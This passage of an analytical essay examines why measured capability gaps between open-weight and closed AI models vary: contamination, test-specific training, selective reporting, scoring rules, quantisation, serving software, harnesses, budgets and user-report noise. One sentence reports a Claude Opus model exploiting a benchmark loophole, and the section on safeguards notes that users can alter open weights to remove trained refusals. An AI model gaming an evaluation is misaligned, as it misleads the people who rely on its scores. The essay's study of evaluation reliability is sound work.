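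Chen and colleagues then disguised the software by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6 to 14 points. The same changes didn't lower scores on tasks written after the models came out, so they probably hadn't just made the tasks harder.

Both scores behind CAISI's 7-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified are therefore probably inflated, and the true gap could be larger or smaller. The benchmark also has flawed tests. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and blamed the tests for 59% of the failures. OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

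If contamination raised every model's score equally, the gap in points would stay the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 models on the original and reworded versions of four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect contamination, since a model that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places. ERNIE therefore looks like an exception. But all 47 models are open-weight and most date from 2024 or earlier, so the study can't show whether today's open-weight models are more contaminated than closed ones. A ranking can also stay the same while the gaps change, as in Zhu's study of prices.

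### Practising for the test

Developers can raise a score without using the test questions. They can write similar tasks, train the model on the expected answer format, or work out what the grader rewards. Much of this is useful, since a model trained to fix thousands of bugs should be better at fixing new ones. The higher score is misleading when the improvement disappears after a small change to the task.

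The startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026 with 113 programming tasks from 91 open-source projects. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the leading closed models had been nearly tied on an older benchmark, but GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, sixteen points more than its nearest competitor. DeepSWE's leaderboard put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 8%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 27 times DeepSeek's on DeepSWE, compared with 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks were also longer and harder, so the models' unfamiliarity with them can't explain all of that difference.

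By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE in Amazon's run. In October, Gavin and Justin Lo had released MaxxBench, a set of 89 DeepSWE tasks with small changes, such as requiring lowercase filenames. But when Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi's score fell from 84% on the original tasks to 68% on the modified ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 63%.

Kimi may not lead Opus 5.5 on the changed tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 71% on the original tasks in Amazon's run, so if the changes didn't affect its score, it would be level with Kimi or slightly ahead. If it lost as much as Kimi did, Kimi would keep its lead. The Los found large drops for many agents, but Qin and colleagues reran only the two open-weight models. Closed models can also benefit from a test's weaknesses. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found Claude Opus exploiting a loophole in a benchmark.

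### The longer lag on private tests

If open-weight models benefit more from familiar tests, they should be further behind on tests that developers can't see. A May 2026 analysis from WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, looked for this pattern in 17 benchmarks. It measured how long open-weight models took to catch up at each score, which gave about 110 data points.

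| | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of benchmarks | 9 | 8 |
| Lag in May 2026 | 4–6 months | 8–10 months |
| Typical content | School maths, exam questions, programming | Research maths, puzzles, long tasks, long stories |
| Source of scores | Epoch AI ran three; most others include scores from developers or other submitters | One organisation for each benchmark |

The lag followed a similar path in both groups. It was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the trend is more likely to be real. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference after July 2024.

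Claude Opus 4.7 first selected the data points to use, and the team overruled some of its choices, always to include more data.

The team thinks developers of open-weight models probably do less to filter test questions out of their training data, train their models more for known tests, or both. That is plausible, but the private tests differ from the public ones in other ways that could also lengthen the lag.

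To keep the questions in private tests secret, testers often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and use an outside provider that promises not to keep the data. WeirdML, METR and Epoch AI all do this. If the provider runs the model badly, the model scores lower and the lag looks longer than it is. Public tests have less of this problem because their questions aren't secret.

Some of the private tests also weren't fully private for closed developers. OpenAI had access to some of the material in FrontierMath, which supplies two of the eight private benchmarks. The two ARC puzzle benchmarks are only semi-private, and some of their tasks have passed through the APIs of closed models. If this exposure helped closed models reach a score earlier, the measured lag is longer than the true one.

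The lag was clearly longest on reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so we can't tell whether open-weight models lag there because the questions are secret or because they are weak at reasoning. Many of the public scores also come from developers, who choose settings that suit their own models. To separate these effects, someone would have to write public and secret tasks of the same kind and run every model on both in the same way.

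The study is therefore good evidence that the lag was longer on these private tests, but weaker evidence that secrecy was the reason. The team suspects that the lag is even longer on real work, because even private tests resemble tasks that developers train on, though it calls this speculation.

The lag on a single private test can be far from the average. In an earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the WeirdML team reported that open-weight models hadn't caught up with OpenAI's o1 on its WeirdML benchmark eleven months after the first o1 model came out. On the Progress Index, R1 matched o1-preview in a little over four months.

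Other private tests show almost no gap. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives agents 100 private hacking exercises without access to the source code. In November, Claude Opus 5 solved 22 of them, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the closed Grok 4.6 each solved 21. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 12. The newest closed models are not among the ranking's leaders, and DeepSeek ran at its maximum effort setting while Opus 5 ran one step lower. Still, an open-weight model can do well on tasks its developer has never seen.

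### Choosing what to report

A developer that publishes only its best results can shorten the apparent lag without contamination or special training. Suppose a model's true lag averages eight months over 20 tests, with a standard deviation of four months. The average reported lag will be about five months if the developer publishes only the ten most favourable tests, and about three months if it publishes only the best five.

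Developers of closed models also choose what to publish. In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in the same week as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026) notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores alone would make Muse Spark look like the best of the three for agentic coding, with Fable far behind. He doesn't think the scores support that conclusion, because the developers gave so little information about their tools, prompts and methods.

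CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro compares results on two sets of tests. V4 Pro is roughly level with the leading American models on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, but well behind on the second set. That set is also selective, because CAISI included only tests from its own suite on which DeepSeek trailed. The eight-month estimate avoids this problem because it uses the whole suite, including the maths contests on which the models were nearly tied, and CAISI says it committed to that suite in advance.

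Some readers thought the suite was slanted. One commenter on a programmers' forum noted that two of the largest gaps were on CAISI's own tests, PortBench and the hacking challenges. The commenter's preferred explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks. But a less charitable reader could say that the US government had found American models best on tests that only the US government could run. An evaluator might also overlook faults in its set-up that affect a foreign model, and the commenter wouldn't have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

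Because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, it couldn't drop one after seeing DeepSeek do well on it. But it could still have chosen subjects at the start in which American models were already known to be strong. CAISI's report also doesn't include a dated list of the tests, so outsiders have to take the commitment on trust.

Other details make a deliberate slant less likely. PortBench isn't public, but the hacking challenges come from a platform run by Arizona State University, although CAISI selected them. The gap is also about as large on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation built, as it is on PortBench. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same budget for each test. To check its installation of DeepSeek, it reproduced the developer's own score on GPQA Diamond. (That is a multiple-choice test, so the check wouldn't reveal a problem that affected only agents.)

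CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore better than DeepSeek's estimate of two months for someone whose work resembles CAISI's mix of subjects. The WeirdML team's result for private tests is similar to CAISI's, but both use ARC-AGI-2, so they aren't fully independent. DeepSeek's estimate may be more accurate for science questions or school maths.

The evaluator also chooses which models to compare against. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench in July was 9 points below CAISI's score for GPT-5.5. The joint British and American test instead compared it with unnamed American models that averaged 76%, 44 points above Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The larger gap may be the right one for a government worried about the most capable systems, but outsiders can't tell whether the public could use those unnamed models.

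### Changing the scoring rule

A different scoring rule can reverse the gap, even with the same models and tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on 50 cyber-defence tasks. In each task, an agent reads about an attack, searches computer logs for traces of it, and writes a rule to detect it. The benchmark scores several stages of this work, mostly by what the agent did or mentioned along the way. Garg and colleagues added measures of what the agent submitted.

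| Stage | Original score, open-weight | Original score, closed | New measure, open-weight | New measure, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the attack techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Querying the logs | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Final detection query | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Final rule in a portable format | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

(These are medians, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

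Under the new scoring, the open-weight models' median lead on the first two stages became a deficit. On the first stage, the original scoring gives credit for a correct technique anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so an agent can score well by mentioning many techniques. The new scoring counts only the techniques listed in the submitted rule. The three GPT-5.6 models gained most from the change. Their reasoning is encrypted, so the original scorer may have missed correct answers in it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 doesn't return its reasoning as text either and scored well under both methods.

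In the second stage, an agent passes the original check if at least two different queries return results. GPT-5.6 Terra did this on only 52% of tasks. Garg and colleagues instead checked whether the agent had tested its final query before submitting it, and Terra had done so every time. The new check is more relevant to someone who plans to use the query. The original rewards exploration, which might matter more to someone studying how agents investigate an attack.

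Although the medians reversed, the best closed and open-weight models were never more than 0.04 apart at any stage under the new measures. Several small models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, pull down the open-weight median. A security team free to choose any of the 26 models would find almost no gap between the two kinds, whichever rule it used.

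## Why the same model performs differently in different hands

Two people can give the same model the same test and get different scores. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the harness and the token budget. People testing a model under the same name may therefore be testing different setups, and if the model is open-weight, even the exact values of the weights may differ.

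### Numerical precision

A weight stored in 16 bits can have about 65,000 different values. Quantisation saves memory by rounding the weights to a coarser scale, usually 8 bits (at most 256 values) or 4 bits (16 values). The 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would need 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4. A provider can serve the smaller version on fewer chips, so it has a reason to substitute that version for the original, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out.

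CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check for faults and for damage from the rounding, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. The match is good evidence that CAISI's installation worked, but weaker evidence that rounding does no damage, because Z.ai may have measured its own scores on the 8-bit version too.

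*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six labelled as 8-bit or "turbo" scored 5.5 points lower than the thirteen 16-bit ones on one maths test and 9 points lower on another, AIME 2025. These figures are uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and the study gives the spread between the best and worst versions as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. OpenAI originally published most of the model's weights in a 4-bit format, so the lower scores may be due to something other than precision in how those six versions run.

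Quantisation is mainly a problem when comparing open-weight models, because anyone can host them at any precision. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenRouter could by default serve versions of a model at different precisions under the same name. Users would struggle to notice the difference. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an auditor can reliably detect quantisation from the probabilities a model gives to each token, but only with a trusted copy to compare against. Tests that use only the model's text struggle to detect it.

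### The provider's software

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, and software around it reads the request and runs the tool. After complaints about how Kimi K2 did this on other companies' services, Moonshot published a test for them, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider. It then checks whether the model calls a tool when it would on Moonshot's own API, and whether the calls have the right format. These are some of the results for two versions of the model on 15 November 2025:

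| Served by | Correctly formatted calls, K2 0905 | Correctly formatted calls, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 87% |
| Chutes | 97% | 83% |
| vLLM (free serving software) | 76% | 87% |
| Together | 72% | 85% |

DeepInfra was perfect with one version and got 13% of calls wrong with the other, so a provider's good result on one model says little about the next. Format isn't everything, either. With K2 0905, every call on Groq had the right format, but Groq's agreement with Moonshot's API about when to call a tool was only 70%, and Nebius's was 51%. (Moonshot's API agrees with itself about 84% of the time, since the model's output is partly random.)

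Moonshot competes with these companies for customers, so it benefits from their looking bad. But an engineer working with vLLM ran into the same problem independently. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the K2 0905 weights on Moonshot's test and getting 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's API. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often carried on with the text instead of calling a tool.
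- It converted empty messages into a form that ended up in the prompt as stray characters.
- It threw away some calls because their labels departed slightly from the expected pattern.

After Moonshot updated the files that come with the weights, the count rose to about 1,000. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that makes this impossible, so the API's 100% score reflects the model and the Enforcer together.

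An evaluator who tested K2 on vLLM before these fixes would have found it nearly useless as an agent. Faults like these could explain part of the longer lag on private tests.

Moonshot AI has since expanded its checks. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six, including a maths test that requires very long answers because short tests can miss damage from quantisation. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is more testing than most customers will do before choosing a provider.

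Providers also differ in ways that can determine whether a task is possible. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that providers tend to list similar prices for the same open-weight model but differ more in speed, error handling and maximum input length. A model can't search the whole of a document that exceeds its provider's input limit. Li and colleagues used data from their own company's service and didn't measure the quality of answers.

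### Settings and prompts

A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Before the pick, a setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities by raising the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose one token has an 80% chance and another 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 makes them 16 to 1, which raises the likelier token's chance to 94%, and a temperature of 2 makes them 2 to 1, which lowers it to 67%. Over thousands of tokens, the wrong temperature can make a model's output repetitive or error-prone.

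When users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong settings of this kind, but it doesn't say how many points were lost. Its API now enforces a temperature of 1 when the model is reasoning. People who run the weights themselves can still set the temperature wrong. The developer of a closed model can prevent such mistakes, but users then often don't know the settings.

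Reasoning effort affects the performance of both open-weight and frontier models. It changed Opus 5.5's score on the Artificial Analysis index by 23 points. But more effort doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort for four closed models across several benchmarks, and the higher setting gave equal or worse results in 21 of 36 cases. Those models date from 2025, and some of the benchmarks are small enough that chance could explain part of this result.

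The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. GLM-5.2's maths scores fell by 5 to 10% without the Z.ai prompt, which only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating, in that order, and gives no help with the maths. On the SMT contest, leaving it out would have turned GLM-5.2's near tie with GPT-5.5 into a clear gap. A prompt written for GPT-5.5 might raise its score too, but only slightly, because it already scored 99%.

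With closed products, the user often can't see the whole prompt. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, note that nearly all chat products add a hidden prompt before the user's first message. The same model may therefore receive different instructions in a chat window than through the API.

### The harness

A poor harness can hide most of what a model can do. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code. The page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues run, lists scores of 33% with a general-purpose harness and 42% with one made for this benchmark. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists 78% for the same model in Anthropic's harness. According to a note on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Claude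 Code's advantage was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors, and the team then declared the benchmark solved.

Most swaps between good harnesses change much less. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs with the same model and harness, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Even Anthropic's own model, Opus 5.5, had no clear advantage in Claude Code, where it solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

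On a larger set of 445 tasks, however, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. A likely cause is that Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, while OpenCode lets the attempt end. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though a rise of that size could be due to chance.

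Some of these exceptions change the gap between open-weight and closed models. On the 45 hard tasks, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed Opus 5.5 by 37 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 24 in OpenCode. On the larger, easier set, it trailed by roughly 10 to 12 points in all three harnesses.

The CORE-Bench result and Liu and Han's are compatible. Liu and Han compared three mature harnesses, all properly connected to the benchmark. They cite another study in which one harness scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a full one. So a small gap between two well-maintained harnesses is usually noise, but a very low score may reflect the set-up more than the model.

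Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, also found no general advantage for a developer's own harness. On 80 private programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49% with Anthropic's harness and 50% with a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 56% with OpenAI's harness and 54% with the neutral one. For Opus, the better harness may depend on the type of task. Anthropic's was 9 points behind the neutral one on work in existing software projects and 24 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and only 19 were contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test.

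Outside programming, the harness may matter more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how far its rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of model-harness pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding more tasks would barely improve the reliability of the model rankings, because the main source of uncertainty is that each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. The lowest score was for web browsing, where Kapoor and colleagues had found that Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. Testing both companies' models in a single browsing harness would therefore have unintentionally favoured one of them.

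### Budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens or time fails, even if it was about to succeed. CAISI counts an output token in full and a new input token at 23%. It adds 2% each time the agent sends an input token, including the first, because an agent resends its whole history at every step. The limit on SWE-bench Verified was 500,000 weighted tokens.

Under such a rule, a harness with long instructions leaves fewer tokens for the task. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Over 100 steps, the difference would use up about 7% of CAISI's budget. CAISI avoided this problem by using one simple harness for every model. It also matters whether the limit is in tokens or dollars, because at Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch price, a dollar would buy twice as many tokens from it as from Opus 5.5.

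Time limits penalise slow providers. The fastest version of gpt-oss-120B that Gao and colleagues measured produced text 12 times as fast as the slowest, so two people with the same open-weight model and the same deadline could get very different amounts of work from it. Results also depend on how the evaluator grades unfinished runs. Arjmandi stopped each agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever it had written by then. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a working solution. Arjmandi had originally planned to count every timeout as a failure, which would have marked all 22 wrong.

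A third limit is the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), an agent with a window of only 20,480 tokens solved 43 of 169 programming tasks when the harness kept the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and stepped in whenever the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a wide window, the two versions did about equally well on two of three benchmarks. A good harness therefore probably helps most when people run an open-weight model on their own computer, where memory is limited.

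### Safeguards

Developers of closed models train them to refuse some requests and also add filters that can block a request or an answer. CAISI's capability tests used non-public versions of the closed models, with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place.

The filters should rarely matter for maths or ordinary bug fixing. On ExploitBench, though, GPT-5.5 would lose its lead over GLM-5.2 if they halved its score. GLM-5.2 has no such filters when people run it themselves, and it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals. If it had refused, users could have altered the weights to remove the refusals, which nobody outside the developer can do with a closed model.

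Both set-ups are useful. A government that wants to know how capable the leading laboratories' models are should look at the results without filters, while a company choosing a model for authorised security testing needs results from the version it can buy.

### When a closed model changes

Someone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the same weights again years later. Michaelov and colleagues argue that research on closed models lacks this stability, a problem they call the versioning problem. Developers have changed ChatGPT without announcing it. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. The models didn't necessarily get better or worse at maths, since a new tendency to guess "yes" or "no" can have the same effect. Even so, the older score is a poor guide to the newer model. Nobody can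 repeat the full comparison, because OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions.

The paper describes two further problems. Credit assignment is the difficulty of telling whether a result comes from the model or from the hidden prompts, filters, searches and other software around it. Information restriction means that users of a fully closed product see only text, without the probabilities that would show how confident the model was. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that something is possible, because that takes only one success. They consider open weights sufficient for comparing models, but closed models adequate only in principle, if someone first deals with the versioning and credit assignment problems.

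Moonshot's experience is a reason to doubt that last step. It writes that the more open the weights and the more varied the ways of running them, "the less controllable the quality becomes". Moonshot wasn't replying to the paper, and it has its own API to sell, but the evidence from vLLM supports its claim. The same weights can produce different results when the software around them changes. Michaelov and colleagues partly allow for this by asking researchers to report their software and hardware. But in arguing for open weights, they assume that researchers can run the model themselves, and few can do that with a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Those who use a provider instead face much the same versioning problem as users of closed models.

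Open weights still make it easier to find the cause when something goes wrong. The engineer who fixed K2 on vLLM found the fault by building the prompt by hand and comparing it with what the software had sent. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could trace a fault in those companies' services this way.

The credit assignment problem also matters less to buyers than to scientists. A company that pays for a closed product gets the model, prompts and filters together, and can compare that package with an open-weight model in its own harness. Michaelov and colleagues accept comparisons of complete products if the versions stay fixed.

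That condition is hard to meet for estimates of the lag, because they depend on old closed models. To show that a new open-weight model matches a closed one from eight months earlier on a new test, someone has to run both, which is no longer possible once the developer has withdrawn the older model.

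## Why one user's results do not carry over to others

Two people who use the same models with the same provider, harness and settings can disagree about the gap and both be right if their work differs. A user report is one person's account of how models did on that person's own work, and it is best treated as a small experiment with one participant.

### What a user report measures

How well someone does with a model depends on:

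- the model's overall quality
- the user's mix of tasks, which may be easy or hard and may suit one model better than another
- the user's skill with AI in general, including how clearly they write prompts
- the fit between the user and this particular model, such as prompting habits that it happens to handle well
- luck, meaning which tasks came up and what the model happened to produce.

Comparing two models on the same tasks mostly cancels the effects of task difficulty and user skill, because hard tasks lower both scores and a skilled user gets more out of both models. The measured gap still combines the difference in overall quality with luck and any advantage the user's tasks and habits give one model. Only the difference in overall quality is the same for other users. A report on a single model is harder to interpret, because a user whose open-weight model "solves everything" may just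 have easy work.

For a blog post in April 2026, Willison gave his usual drawing prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 and to a 21-gigabyte quantised version of an open-weight Qwen model. Qwen drew the bicycle frame correctly, but Opus got it wrong twice, the second time at its maximum thinking setting. Willison wondered whether Alibaba had trained Qwen on his prompt, so he asked both models for a flamingo on a unicycle. He again preferred Qwen's drawing, partly because of a comment about sunglasses in the drawing's code.

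If the two models were equally good at such drawings, Qwen would still win both prompts a quarter of the time. Even if Qwen is better at them, drawing them is one narrow task. Willison calls the test a joke and very much doubts that Qwen is more useful overall. He also says that before this result, better pelican drawings had generally come from more useful models. That pattern is to be expected, because the models he had compared since 2024 differed enormously in ability, and almost any task can separate models that far apart.

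In October, Willison had Kimi K3.1 Pro draw three pelicans, one at each of its reasoning settings. One drawing per setting is too few to tell whether a difference between the drawings came from the setting or from luck.

One developer sometimes chose the small open-weight Qwen3.6 27B over Claude Opus 4.6 because supervising it meant keeping in touch with the code. That choice depended on the developer's skill and way of working. The same developer thought frontier models were clearly better for people who stop reading the code altogether. A beginner who couldn't spot the small model's mistakes would probably have a much worse time with it.

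### How much luck matters

In an invented example, a user tries models A and B on 20 tasks. A solves 15 and B solves 12. Both models solve ten of the same tasks and both fail another three, so those thirteen don't help the user choose between them. A's lead comes from the other seven, of which A alone solves five and B alone solves two.

If the models were equally good, each of those seven tasks would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. There are 21 ways for seven tosses to give five heads, 7 ways to give six and 1 way to give seven. Doubling the total to allow for a lead in either direction, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 is

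p = 2 × (21 + 7 + 1) / 2⁷ ≈ 0.45

Two equally good models that disagreed on seven tasks would therefore produce a lead this big nearly half the time. But A's lead is 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 25, so A could be anywhere from 40 points better to 10 points worse, and the result isn't evidence that the models are equally good. If the same pattern held over 80 tasks, with A alone solving 20 and B alone solving 8, p would fall to 0.04.

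That calculation treats each task's outcome as fixed, but the outcome can change when the user runs the same model again. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, includes pairs of runs that should have been identical. They used a temperature of 0, which in principle makes a model pick the most likely token every time. Even so, the outcome changed between pass and fail on 11.5% of 980 tasks for one model and 12.7% of 820 tasks for GLM-5. Liu and Han's repeated runs on hard SWE-bench tasks gave a similar figure, 13%.

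Many of these changes cancel out over a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense claim that agents had to process in office software. On the first run, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and a Gemini model 0.10. On the third, Qwen scored 0.10 and Gemini 0.70. The task was chosen because it was a striking case, but a user with only one expense claim to file could not have known that it was unusual.

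Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how this variation affects a team with a single task. They gave coding agents a program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three harnesses with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

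The six averages differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of a typical pairing. A team that compared two harnesses on the same model by running each three times would prefer the worse one 28 to 44% of the time.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. The average score rose by 0.0091, which is seven standard errors from zero, so the larger model is almost certainly better at this task. But a team that ran each model once would still see the smaller one win 28% of the time. The usual rule of thumb for the number of runs needed to detect a difference is

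16 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 16 × (0.0104 / 0.0091)² ≈ 21

for each model. Few people run the same job 42 times before recommending a model.

Sharing only the best run makes one user's results even less likely to carry over to others. In this study, ten of the 312 runs in the main comparison broke the rules about which data the agent could use, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

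Evaluators don't always run open-weight and closed models the same number of times. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, ran closed models three times and open-weight ones once. Two of the closed models differed by 0.001, but their scores varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the difference doesn't show which model is better. How much the open-weight models' scores vary is unknown, because each was run only once.

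### One try hides inconsistency

A user who asks each question once can also miss a difference in reliability between models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a photo. The questions came in groups of four that differed slightly in names, wording or images, and each model tried every question six times.

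The five best models got 96 to 98% of single tries right. A stricter measure is how often a model would get every question in a family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same models averaged 86% on this measure. Differences between models were also larger on it. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

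About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes, so two users can ask the same question and get different answers. Small changes to a question can also affect whether models get it right. In one family of similar questions, the 18 models failed 78 of 108 tries at one version, but only 11 of 324 tries at the other three. A user who asked the first version could conclude that AI can't do this kind of problem, while most users who asked one of the others would see no difficulty.

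Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, all closed, so their results don't show whether open-weight models are less consistent. They also chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. The comparison between Opus and Astra still illustrates how the gap depends on what the user needs. Someone who asks a few questions a day would barely notice a difference of 6.6 points, but a company that runs an unsupervised process thousands of times would care about the difference of 29.4 points.

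### Skilled users bring different work

A user's skill is hard to separate from their mix of tasks, because people who are good with AI give it harder work. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had AI models label about 21,000 conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public. The labels covered the user's skill with AI, the task's complexity and any signs of failure.

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
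|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with some sign of failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |

Multiplying the last two rows, the most skilled users had a visible failure in about 38% of their conversations and the least skilled in about 3%. If everyone posted an honest account of what they saw, the experts would make ChatGPT look far less reliable than the beginners would. (How well people notice failures is a separate problem, but here it adds to the difference in tasks.)

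These figures probably exaggerate the effect of skill. The AI models rated users' skill from the conversations and counted questioning the answers as a sign of skill, so users rated as skilled were almost bound to have more visible failures. ChatGPT's model also changed over the 27 months of the data. But the difference in task complexity is big enough that it would be unwise to compare one user's failure rate with another's.

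In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) separated skill from difficulty more carefully. They used data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model. Some worked with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and others with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55.5% |
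| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 39% |
| GPT-4o alone | 71% |

The closed model led by 32 points when the models worked alone, but by about six points when people worked with them. A benchmark of the models alone would have greatly overstated how much these people gained from using the closed model.

Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory to estimate each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, so someone who is good at physics isn't necessarily good at solving physics problems with an AI model. A person one standard deviation above average at working with AI had about twice the average person's odds of answering correctly. That difference is larger than the one between the two models, whose six-point gap at scores of around 75% corresponds to odds only about 1.4 times as high.

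The models date from 2024, though, and people could often answer the questions without help. In agentic work the user may contribute only the instructions, and so have less chance to make up for a weak model's mistakes. The study did find that people who were good at working with AI gained most on the questions that the AI usually got right. If that holds generally, skilled users should see a somewhat bigger gap between a strong model and a weak one.

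### Fit and taste

Two users can differ in how good they think two models are and still agree on which is better. They will disagree about that only if one model suits one of them more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for such disagreement in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. It ranked the models separately for each of 115 active users and compared each ranking with the overall one.

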